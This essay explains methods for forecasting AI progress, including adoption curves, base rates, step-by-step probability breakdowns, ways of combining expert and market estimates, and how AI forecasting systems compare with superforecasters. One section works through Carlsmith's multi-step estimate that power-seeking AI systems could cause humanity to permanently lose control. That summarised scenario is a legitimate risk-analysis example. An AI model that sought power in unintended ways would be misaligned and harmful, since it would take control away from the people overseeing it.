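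Others reply that the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 may need no explanation. Even good forecasters are sometimes surprised, and these underestimates may be one large miss with a shared cause, like the four tournament results. One large miss is weak evidence against a method that works elsewhere.

This reply was stronger a year ago. The forecasters who said 5% in the summer of 2026 could already see that earlier forecasts had been too low, and an error repeated after a warning is harder to attribute to bad luck. Sarma and colleagues also find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved to earlier dates, though the people behind them were watching the same AI systems improve. However, the Navier–Stokes proof still awaits independent confirmation, and the 2025 survey respondents' forecasts were close on most benchmarks.

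The two sides disagree partly about which history to count. Someone who extrapolates from the last few years of AI progress is also using the past, but their reference class is recent AI rather than technology in general. Nardo thinks this extrapolation worked for AI's abilities because people took the graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction, and that the same forecasters did much worse on politics and culture. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots and AI agents, but wrongly expected a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. *AI 2027* was roughly on track about the technology but wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

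There is therefore less reason to abandon base rates for the question about US firms, which is about how businesses behave, than for questions about what AI can do. The 2040 question falls in between because it is about AI's ability at professionals' real work rather than on benchmarks. Naam reports that the length of research task AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

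One compromise is to forecast mainly from AI's recent progress and reserve some probability for the outside view. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. Part of the remaining 25% is there in case people who regard AI as a normal technology are right. This implies a chance between 50% and 75% by 2040, far above the 16% from Laplace's rule, although the definition is less demanding than the one in the 2040 question.

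The next few years should help settle the dispute. If AI is an exception, forecasts that start from history and adjust slightly will keep coming out too low, even when the forecasters know what happened in 2026, and forecasts that extend the recent trend will keep beating them. If the past misses were a single run of bad luck, new forecasts should come out too high about as often as too low, and AI should fall short of the recent trend on some of the measures where it has beaten expectations.

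Suppose someone who thinks AI is an exception gives an 85% chance that most of next year's AI results will exceed the median forecasts, while someone who blames bad luck gives 50%. If most results exceed the forecasts, that favours the first view by only 1.7 to 1, and three such years in a row would favour it by about 5 to 1. A single year in which most results fell short would favour the second view by more than 3 to 1.

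## Adjusting the number with trends and step-by-step breakdowns

Earlier office technologies gave a starting probability of about 33% for the question about US firms, but that number doesn't account for how fast firms are adopting AI now. A forecaster can adjust it by extending the recent trend or by breaking the event into steps. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumes the current trend will continue, so the trend is a sensible place to begin. However, the same figures fit several trends.

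### Three curves through two readings

The share of firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% at the end of July 2026, a gain of four percentage points in about eight months. Another 53 months, or 6.625 periods of eight months, remain until the end of December 2030. If the share gains four points in each period, it ends at

$$22 + 4 \times 6.625 = 48.5\%$$

A straight line can't continue forever, because it eventually passes 100%. Technologies often spread along an S-curve instead. Growth is slow at first, when few firms have the technology and others rarely see it in use. It is fastest in the middle and slows again when the only firms left have little use for the technology. In the most common version, the logistic curve, the share p of firms with the technology approaches a ceiling c, and the ratio p/(c − p) grows by the same factor in every period.

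With a ceiling of 100%, this ratio is the odds. They rose from 18/82, or 0.220, to 22/78, or 0.282, a factor of 1.285. Over 6.625 periods that factor compounds to 5.26, so the odds reach 1.48 and the share reaches 1.48/2.48, or about 60%.

With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio rose from 18/42 to 22/38, a factor of 1.351. Compounding that factor gives 7.33, which raises the ratio to 4.25. The share is then 60% × 4.25/5.25, or about 49%.

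| Curve | December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2030 | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% | March 2031 |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 32.5% | 41% | 60% | December 2029 |
| S-curve, ceiling 60% | 31.4% | 38% | 49% | May 2031 |

We can't tell from two readings which curve is right, because all three curves pass through both. The curves stay within two points of each other until the end of 2027. We can't infer the ceiling from the readings either. Computers reached 84% of Australian businesses by 2001, so office technologies can go well past 60%. But small firms lag behind with AI too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. The survey question is about the share of firms, so the figure can't reach half unless a great many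 small firms start using AI.

### How much the readings themselves could be off

The extrapolation multiplies a four-point gap, and any error in it, by more than six. The Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, gives the first reading under the broader wording as 17.3%. Starting from 17.3% instead of 18%, the straight line ends at 53% and the S-curves end at 67% and 52%, which puts all three above the threshold.

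The readings in between were also uneven. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use hovered between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. The straight line would have risen from just over 18% to about 20.5% in that time. Someone who looked only at those months could reasonably have concluded that adoption was flat.

Adding older readings would make the projection worse. Under the narrower wording, the share was 10% in September 2025. The change of wording almost doubled reported use, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. Anyone who joined the two series would see a gain of more than seven points in two months and expect half of all firms to use AI by August 2026.

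Firms' plans are some evidence that the rise to 22% was real. In the working paper's survey period, which ended in January 2026, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the July figure matched. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in the first half of 2025. But firms weren't asked about 2030, and few could say much about it.

### From three curves to a probability

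To get a probability, the forecaster has to estimate how far the outcome could fall from each curve, because a projected share of 48.5% is not a probability of 48.5%. Suppose each reading has a standard error of half a point, meaning that random sampling typically puts it off by about that much. The straight-line projection then has a standard error of about five points. If the errors follow a bell curve, 50% lies 0.3 standard errors above the projection, and the probability of reaching it is 38%. The same calculation gives 89% for the S-curve with a ceiling of 100% and 33% for the one with a ceiling of 60%.

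These probabilities assume that the true pace of adoption stays constant, which is unlikely over more than four years. Sampling error alone makes the measured pace uncertain by about 18%. A recession, a price rise or a much better product could easily change the true pace by more than that. Suppose the forecaster allows for a typical error of 40% in the pace from all causes combined.

| Curve | Pace needed to reach 50% in time | Probability, sampling error only | Probability, pace uncertain by 40% |
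|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 6% faster than measured | 38% | 44% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 24% slower is still enough | 89% | 72% |
| S-curve, ceiling 60% | 8% faster than measured | 33% | 42% |

The average of the last column is about 53%. The 40% is a judgement, but the average doesn't depend much on it, because one curve ends well above the threshold and the other two just below. The choice of curves affects the average far more. For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 45% would fit the two readings just as well but give almost no chance of reaching 50%.

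### Why steady growth looks slow at first

Suppose 1% of firms use a technology and that share doubles every year. The growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, but on an ordinary chart it looks small for years. After three years, 92% of firms still don't use the technology, so a sceptic can truthfully say that hardly anyone does. Someone who extends the first year's gain of one percentage point a year would expect 7% after six years, when doubling takes the share to 64%. This leads people to dismiss the technology early in the curve.

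Later in the shift, the opposite error is to assume that fast growth will continue. One more doubling would take the share from 64% to 128%, which is impossible, so growth must have slowed by then. The mistake is obvious with a percentage, but revenue and computing power have no such visible limit, so a forecaster can extend the steep part of the curve for a long time without reaching a number that looks absurd. Even a straight line can overshoot. On the S-curve with a ceiling of 60%, the share grows by almost seven points a year at the end of 2027. At that pace it would reach about 85% by the end of 2035, though the curve never passes 60%.

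An odds scale works at both ends of an S-curve that levels off at 100%. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds. Doubling the odds also takes 10% to about 18%, 50% to 67%, and 96% to only 98%. Todd had stopped reading benchmark scores in percentage points by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

Whether adoption seems to be speeding up can depend on the scale. Under the narrower wording, the share rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, or about 0.27 percentage points a month. Under the broader wording, it has risen by 0.5 points a month, which looks like an acceleration. But the odds grew by about 4% a month in the earlier period and 3% a month in the later one. The comparison is loose because the wordings differ, but it shows why nobody can check the claim that "AI adoption is accelerating" without knowing the scale.

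### Breaking an event into steps

There is no series of readings to extend for the 2040 question, but a forecaster can divide it into parts. The probability that several things all happen is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

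For example, someone might give a 55% chance that by the end of 2040 AI outperforms the required professionals in most non-physical occupations. If it does, they might give a 60% chance that it also does so in all the others, then 85% that it costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and 90% that it is on sale. Multiplying these gives 25%. The numbers are only illustrative, but in this example the word "every" in the definition lowers the estimate more than the cost or availability requirement does.

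The best-known estimate of this kind in AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and make plans with an understanding of how power works.

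| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
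| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he described as highly unstable. Using low values for every step gave about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to several steps can produce a shift of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the product from 5% to 12%.

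### The multiple-stage objection

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low result even when each step seems likely. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 90% multiply to 53%. Someone who hesitates to put any step above 90% will therefore struggle to give a six-step event much more than an even chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and calculated an overall chance of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. He won the nomination.

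The main error is to treat the stages as independent when they share a cause. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. If the forecaster uses 50% for every stage, the chance of passing all six is 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because a strong candidate has a 53% chance of passing all six and a weak one has almost none. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong and has an 81% chance of passing the other two. Forecasters may know that they should raise the later probabilities and still fail to do so, because it is hard to imagine how surprised they would be if the early stages really happened.

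Yudkowsky adds that a chain of stages leaves out other routes to the same outcome, and that a sceptic can always lower the estimate by listing more stages. He recommends never using the method, but that goes too far, because the formula is correct and some events do need many things to go right. Silver's forecast is also only one case, and *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015.

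Carlsmith anticipated most of the objection. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen without all six of his steps, so he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. But he points out that a forecast with few steps, or none, can hide how many assumptions it depends on. To check whether the number of steps affected his estimate, he also wrote a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test because he was already used to the longer version. Giving the two versions to different people would be a better test.

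Breaking an event into alternative routes can push the answer up in the same way. If someone lists ten independent routes to a technology and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works is 65%. A forecaster who has used a chain of requirements should also try a list of routes. If the two answers are far apart, at least one breakdown contains a mistake.

### Does decomposition make forecasts more accurate?

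MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Breaking the problem down usually helped greatly for very large and unfamiliar quantities. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, but estimates built from parts were wrong by a factor of less than two. For smaller quantities, breaking the problem down often made estimates worse. Direct estimates of annual immigration from Argentina were wrong by a factor of about 5, and estimates from parts by a factor of 47.

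The immigration problem went badly because the parts were no easier to estimate than the total. Errors in the parts also compound if they are in the same direction, so two estimates that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. Both points apply to Carlsmith's steps, some of which seem about as hard to judge as the catastrophe itself.

Those estimates were of quantities, however, and there is much less evidence about probabilities. In two experiments with business students, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) found that answers to 32 general-knowledge questions were more consistent and more accurate when the students judged conditional probabilities and the researchers combined them. Combining several judgements seems to have cancelled some random error and made the answers less extreme. But the questions had known answers, and the students did not have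 to imagine a long sequence of future events.

In the most recent test, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026) had AI systems forecast events in late 2025 with and without first answering smaller questions. Answering the smaller questions first improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. The systems used those answers as extra information and did not multiply them, so the result is stronger evidence for breaking a question down to think it through than for chains like Silver's. Some of the gain may come from the extra work. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review that found very few controlled tests, makes the same point about studies of people.

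A structured method can also fail to improve accuracy. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* compared analysts trained in a standard technique for weighing competing hypotheses with colleagues who used no set method, and the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. In both groups, splitting a possibility into named parts changed the probability analysts gave it. Correcting the numbers afterwards worked much better. Making each analyst's probabilities add up properly and then combining estimates across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

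So a breakdown is most useful when the forecaster knows something about the parts that they don't know about the whole. On the 2040 question, this is probably true of cost, because there are records of past AI prices, but much less true of the last few occupations left to automate.

### Why the mean and the median differ

Carlsmith used one number for each step, but he was unsure of all of them. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting prize, argues that this uncertainty changes the result. It uses probabilities from 42 people interested in AI risk, who answered a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed advanced AI would be invented. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe. The essay also reports 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six. About half of the results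 were below 3%, and their geometric mean, a kind of average that gives more weight to low values, was 1.6%.

Suppose, for example, that an event needs two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, so their mean is 25% but their median is 9%. High and low values don't cancel, because one low value makes the product low and multiplying by a high one can't raise it again.

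The essay is right that the typical result can be far below the mean. This matters for planning, since the best policy for a 1% risk may be very different from the best policy for an 81% risk, and it may be worth the effort to find out which we face. But a person who needs one probability should use the mean. In 400 cases like the example, 100 would have an 81% chance, 200 a 9% chance and 100 a 1% chance, so the event would happen about 100 times, or 25% of the time. In the essay's simulations, about 5% of the results were at 50% or higher. Those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so 1.6% is too low to bet on.

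The simulations also picked the answer for each step independently, and the essay acknowledges that the method fails if the steps are related. If the two steps in the example were always both high or both low, their product would be 81% or 1%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. Shared causes raise the answer here for the same reason they raised Trump's chances.

### Mixing the models

A forecaster who has several models and can't tell which is right can give each a weight, multiply its probability by that weight, and add up the results. The weights must sum to 100%. One way of doing this for the 2030 question would be:

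| Model | Weight | Probability of reaching 50% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% | 44% | 8.8 points |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 20% | 72% | 14.4 points |
| S-curve, ceiling 60% | 20% | 42% | 8.4 points |
| Earlier office technologies | 25% | 33% | 8.3 points |
| All of these are wrong | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 44% |

The last row covers futures that none of the models describes. For example, AI might become part of ordinary office software, so that nearly every firm uses it. Owners might then report using it, or stop thinking of it as AI and answer no. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own estimate, suspecting that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them has considered.

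It is hard to choose a probability for a future one hasn't thought of. The 30% here is a little below the base rate, on the grounds that a threshold this far above today's share is easier to miss than to reach. The choice makes little difference, since using 10% or 50% would give a total of 41% or 47%. The weights matter slightly more. Doubling the weight on earlier office technologies, and reducing the weight on the three curves to match, lowers the total to 39%.

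The models for the 2040 question give estimates that are much further apart. Base rates for technology in general suggest about 10%, and a forecast from AI's recent progress might give 50%. With 45% of the weight on each, and the other 10% on a catch-all probability of 25%, the total is about 30%. If the forecaster puts twice as much weight on base rates as on recent progress, the total falls to about 24%, and with those weights reversed it rises to about 36%. Working out how far AI is an exception to the history of other technologies would help more than making either model's estimate more precise.

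## Using other people's estimates and AI forecasters

A forecaster who has reached about 30% for the 2040 question can compare it with published estimates from other people, many of whom know more about AI. Those estimates can improve the forecast, but only if the forecaster knows what each number means and where it came from.

### Reading a published date

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, as defined in the 2040 question. The median expert said 80%. The institute also asked panelists to assume that this will happen before 2100 and estimate when. The median expert then gave a 25% probability by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

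The dates leave out the 20% chance that most of the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying each probability by 80% accounts for this, so "median 2050" means a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than an even chance.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, when the middle column reaches 62.5%. For 2040, a straight line between the 2039 and 2050 values gives about 27% in the middle column, or 22% overall. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier date of 2047, so their overall probability for 2047 is about 40%.

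Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance of it arriving by 2039, if it arrives before 2100, at 60%, 10% and 25%. The medians, 80% and 25%, multiply to 20%. But multiplying each expert's two answers first gives their own probabilities of AGI by 2039, which are 57%, 8% and 10%, with a median of 10%. The institute could avoid this problem by using the second method.

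"25% by 2039" describes a typical expert's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, though people sometimes take it to mean that a quarter of the experts expect AGI by then. The experts may disagree with each other much more or much less than that uncertainty suggests.

A published estimate can also go out of date quickly. Experts in the same survey forecast the time horizon AI would reach on METR's tests, at 80% success, by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, when the record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. At the end of 2026, someone using the panel's AGI dates should therefore consider what has happened since the panelists answered.

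### Combining several numbers

Suppose three equally well-informed people give an event probabilities of 30%, 60% and 90%. The mean and the median are both 60%. Another method is to convert the probabilities to odds, multiply the odds and take the cube root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

$$\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{1/3} \approx 1.80$$

Odds of 1.80 correspond to a probability of about 64%. The methods differ more if the most confident person says 99% instead of 90%. The median stays at 60% and the mean rises to 63%, but the geometric mean of the odds rises to 80%. If anyone says 0%, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others say, unless someone else says 100%, which makes it undefined.

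The best way to combine people's estimates depends on why they disagree. If one person has the right model and nobody can tell who, the mean is right, for the same reason it was right for mixing models of AI adoption. If each person has seen part of the evidence, working with odds makes more sense because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. The median is a good choice when some answers may be mistakes or jokes.

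Averaging forecasts usually helps, but not if too many of the forecasters are poor, so it is better to average a few good ones than everyone who has an opinion. Metaculus (2026) compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of its best human forecasters. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The top bot alone scored −4.51, and the median forecasts of the top two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and a team of all 173 bots did clearly worse than the top ten. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the next tournament the top ten bots scored −0.26 and all 274 together scored −12.08.

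An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50% and each has a different piece of evidence that favours the event by 3 to 1. Each estimates 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would have odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) corrected for this by raising the geometric mean of the odds to a power greater than one. On 69 geopolitical questions answered by more than 1,300 people, the method beat several standard ways of combining forecasts. With a power of 1.5, the 64% above becomes 71%.

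That correction pushes forecasts away from 50%, which can be the wrong direction for an unlikely technology. Suppose the two people start from a base rate of 10% instead. Each says 25% after seeing one piece of 3-to-1 evidence in favour, and someone with both pieces would say 50%. Pushing their average away from 50% would lower it below 25%, when the combined evidence should raise it. On the 2040 question, a forecaster should therefore push the average away from the base rate, and only if the forecasts being averaged rest on different evidence.

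A person can also average two guesses of their own. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked people factual questions twice and found that the average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer. The gain was larger when they waited three weeks before asking again, reaching about a third of the gain from asking someone else. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked people to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and then guess again. This helped more than just guessing again. Both experiments used questions with known answers, so we don't know how much the method would help with a forecast for 2040, but trying it takes little effort.

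### Copied and shared opinions

Ten people who agree may not provide ten pieces of evidence, because they may have read the same report or listened to the same person. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of r, their average is about as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as just under two. So after a few opinions, it is more useful to find someone who reasons differently than more people who agree. For example, the maker of the best open-source bot in the spring Metaculus tournament included xAI's Grok because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models.

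Checking what someone had read before making an estimate helps show whether it is independent. A journalist who gives a 2050 date for AGI, for example, may be repeating LEAP's estimate, and may have forgotten that it assumes AGI arrives this century.

### Knowledge and incentives

The leaders of AI companies have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't. They also benefit if investors, customers and job applicants expect rapid progress. Even sincere leaders are not typical experts, because people who expect AI to advance slowly are less likely to start an AI company.

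Academic critics have no product to sell, and they may notice weaknesses that a company's demonstration leaves out. But a critic known for saying that current methods will fail has a reputation to protect, and people who think AI is overrated are more likely to become known as critics. Superforecasters have a measured track record and less at stake, but they usually know less about the technology, and they underestimated the AI results in the 2022 tournament.

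When someone has a strong incentive to make a statement, its value as evidence depends on how likely they would be to make it even if it were false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company leader would predict AGI by 2040 if it were coming by then, and a 60% chance if it weren't. The prediction is then only 1.5 times as likely if AGI is coming, so it would raise a 30% estimate to 39%. A statement against the speaker's interest is usually stronger evidence. If the same leader announced that progress had stalled, the estimate should fall by much more than the prediction raised it.

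Traders in prediction markets lose money when they are wrong, so they have good reason to be honest and careful. This incentive is much weaker for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 in January 2041 if AGI exists, the market pays no interest, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in fourteen years is worth about 58 cents today. A trader who thinks AGI is 30% likely should pay no more than 17 cents for the contract and no more than 40 cents for the opposite one. If the contract costs between 17 and 60 cents, that trader has no reason to buy either side, so the price could stay far from 30% for years.

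### Deferring or keeping one's own number

The case for deferring to a panel of experts is that most people have no private information about AI in 2040. The experts have collectively read far more than any one person can, and some of their errors cancel out. Someone who disagrees with the panel may feel that their own argument is better, but most others who disagree feel the same way, whether their estimates are higher or lower than the panel's.

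On the other hand, a person may know something the panel doesn't, as the neonatal nurses did. Deference also makes it harder for a group to learn. If a hundred people replace their own estimates with LEAP's 22%, a survey of them will appear to confirm the panel's view while adding no new information. When experts share an error, as many did about AI benchmarks, everyone who defers to them makes it too.

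Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of the estimate. A person contributing to a survey or a team should give the estimate they reached alone, because the others don't already have it. Someone making a decision should use everything they know, including other people's estimates.

For the 2040 question, averaging a personal estimate of 30% with the panel's 22% gives 26%. Giving the panel three times as much weight gives 24%. The choice of weights makes little difference here, but for someone whose own estimate is 70%, the same weights give 46% and 34%. That person should look for the fact or assumption that explains most of the gap. If it is well known, such as the rapid rise in benchmark scores, the panelists have probably already considered it, which is a reason to move closer to their estimate. If it comes from work that few panelists could have seen, the person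 has a better reason to stay further from the panel's estimate.

### How well AI systems forecast

A person can now also ask an AI system for an estimate. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that takes it through a long research process (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an answer in ten minutes (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

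These systems have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

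In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. This means the test could not detect a difference, though one may still exist. The best system, from the British startup Cassi, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

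AI systems have also beaten human forecasters in open competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The people in the Cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, though. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning AI, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

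Metaculus's comparison with its Pros is a harder test. A team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 against the Pros in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, and neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Some individual Pros still beat every bot in 2026, nine of them in the spring and four of the ten in the summer.

Telling the Future said in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026 it said that AI was now close. A change of mind is usually good evidence, but this one counts for a little less because its writer has been working with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

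### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. It argues that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and that teams do better than individuals. It also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, require little judgement about new situations.

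The superforecasters on the LEAP panel had raised similar doubts. Their median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) shows that many of them did not think this would prove much. One noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, some system would eventually pass by chance.

Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the price of each market question, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with the prices at 0.994. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. None clearly beat the price once Dominus adjusted for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came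 closest.

Giving the institute's own baseline models the market price raised their score from 51.5 to 68.1, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Dominus also warns that an answer close to the price doesn't prove a system copied it.

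These are good objections to ForecastBench, but they apply less to the Metaculus tournaments. The Pros there made new forecasts each season, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that the Pros led by a large margin, but that finding covers the tournaments up to mid-2025, not the two in 2026.

Good Judgment also reports a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The cut is therefore only weak evidence that the superforecasters were better than the market, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 to 1. The article gives stronger evidence that the AI depended on the market, since by the system's own explanation it relied heavily on market-based trackers.

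For a personal estimate, the main risk of copying is counting the same opinion twice. If an AI system gives 22% for the 2040 question after finding LEAP's forecast, averaging the two numbers adds no information. The user can ask the system which published forecasts it found and what estimate it would have given without them, although its answer may not be reliable.

### Weak and untested areas

The AI systems' record comes mostly from questions that could be scored within a few months. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon, far shorter than that of the 2030 or 2040 question. Even the best human forecasters are less accurate about more distant events. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as well as regular forecasters could at 60 days. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic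 thinks people still forecast better than AI systems over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

Conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?") are another weak area. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement and were planning a new test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them, but this is the company's view of its own product. Step-by-step breakdowns consist almost entirely of conditional probabilities, so a person who asks an AI system to estimate every step may be using it where it is weakest.

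AI progress may be the hardest subject for these systems. They tended to underestimate it, as the superforecasters did, and there is no simple fix. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that asking an AI forecaster to pretend it expects fast progress doesn't work, because the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

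A model can also greatly overestimate its own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model then gave a probability for each one and tried to solve them over the next few weeks. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or had faulty wording. On the remaining 87, the model's average probability was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

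The probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems. If you picked one solved and one unsolved problem at random, the model would have given the solved one the higher probability about 71% of the time. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose the ones with the highest probabilities, but could have expected to solve about a quarter of them at most.

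The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerated its overconfidence. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates above 50% will include many that it happened to overrate and leave out others that it underrated. The experiment also covers only one model and one field, and some of the problems had similar solutions, so it doesn't justify dividing every AI forecast by six. It is still a reason to trust a model's ranking of possibilities more than its percentages until someone has checked them against outcomes.

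### Asking an AI system about the two examples

People may gain more from working with an AI system than from accepting its answer. In a review of its research up to May 2026, Metaculus (2026) describes an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. The assistant used GPT-4 Turbo, a much weaker model than those available now.

A person can also use the instructions Metaculus gives its own bots as a checklist. Before giving a probability, the bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario each for a no and a yes. Metaculus also tells the bot that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for most questions, but it may partly explain why such systems underestimate AI.

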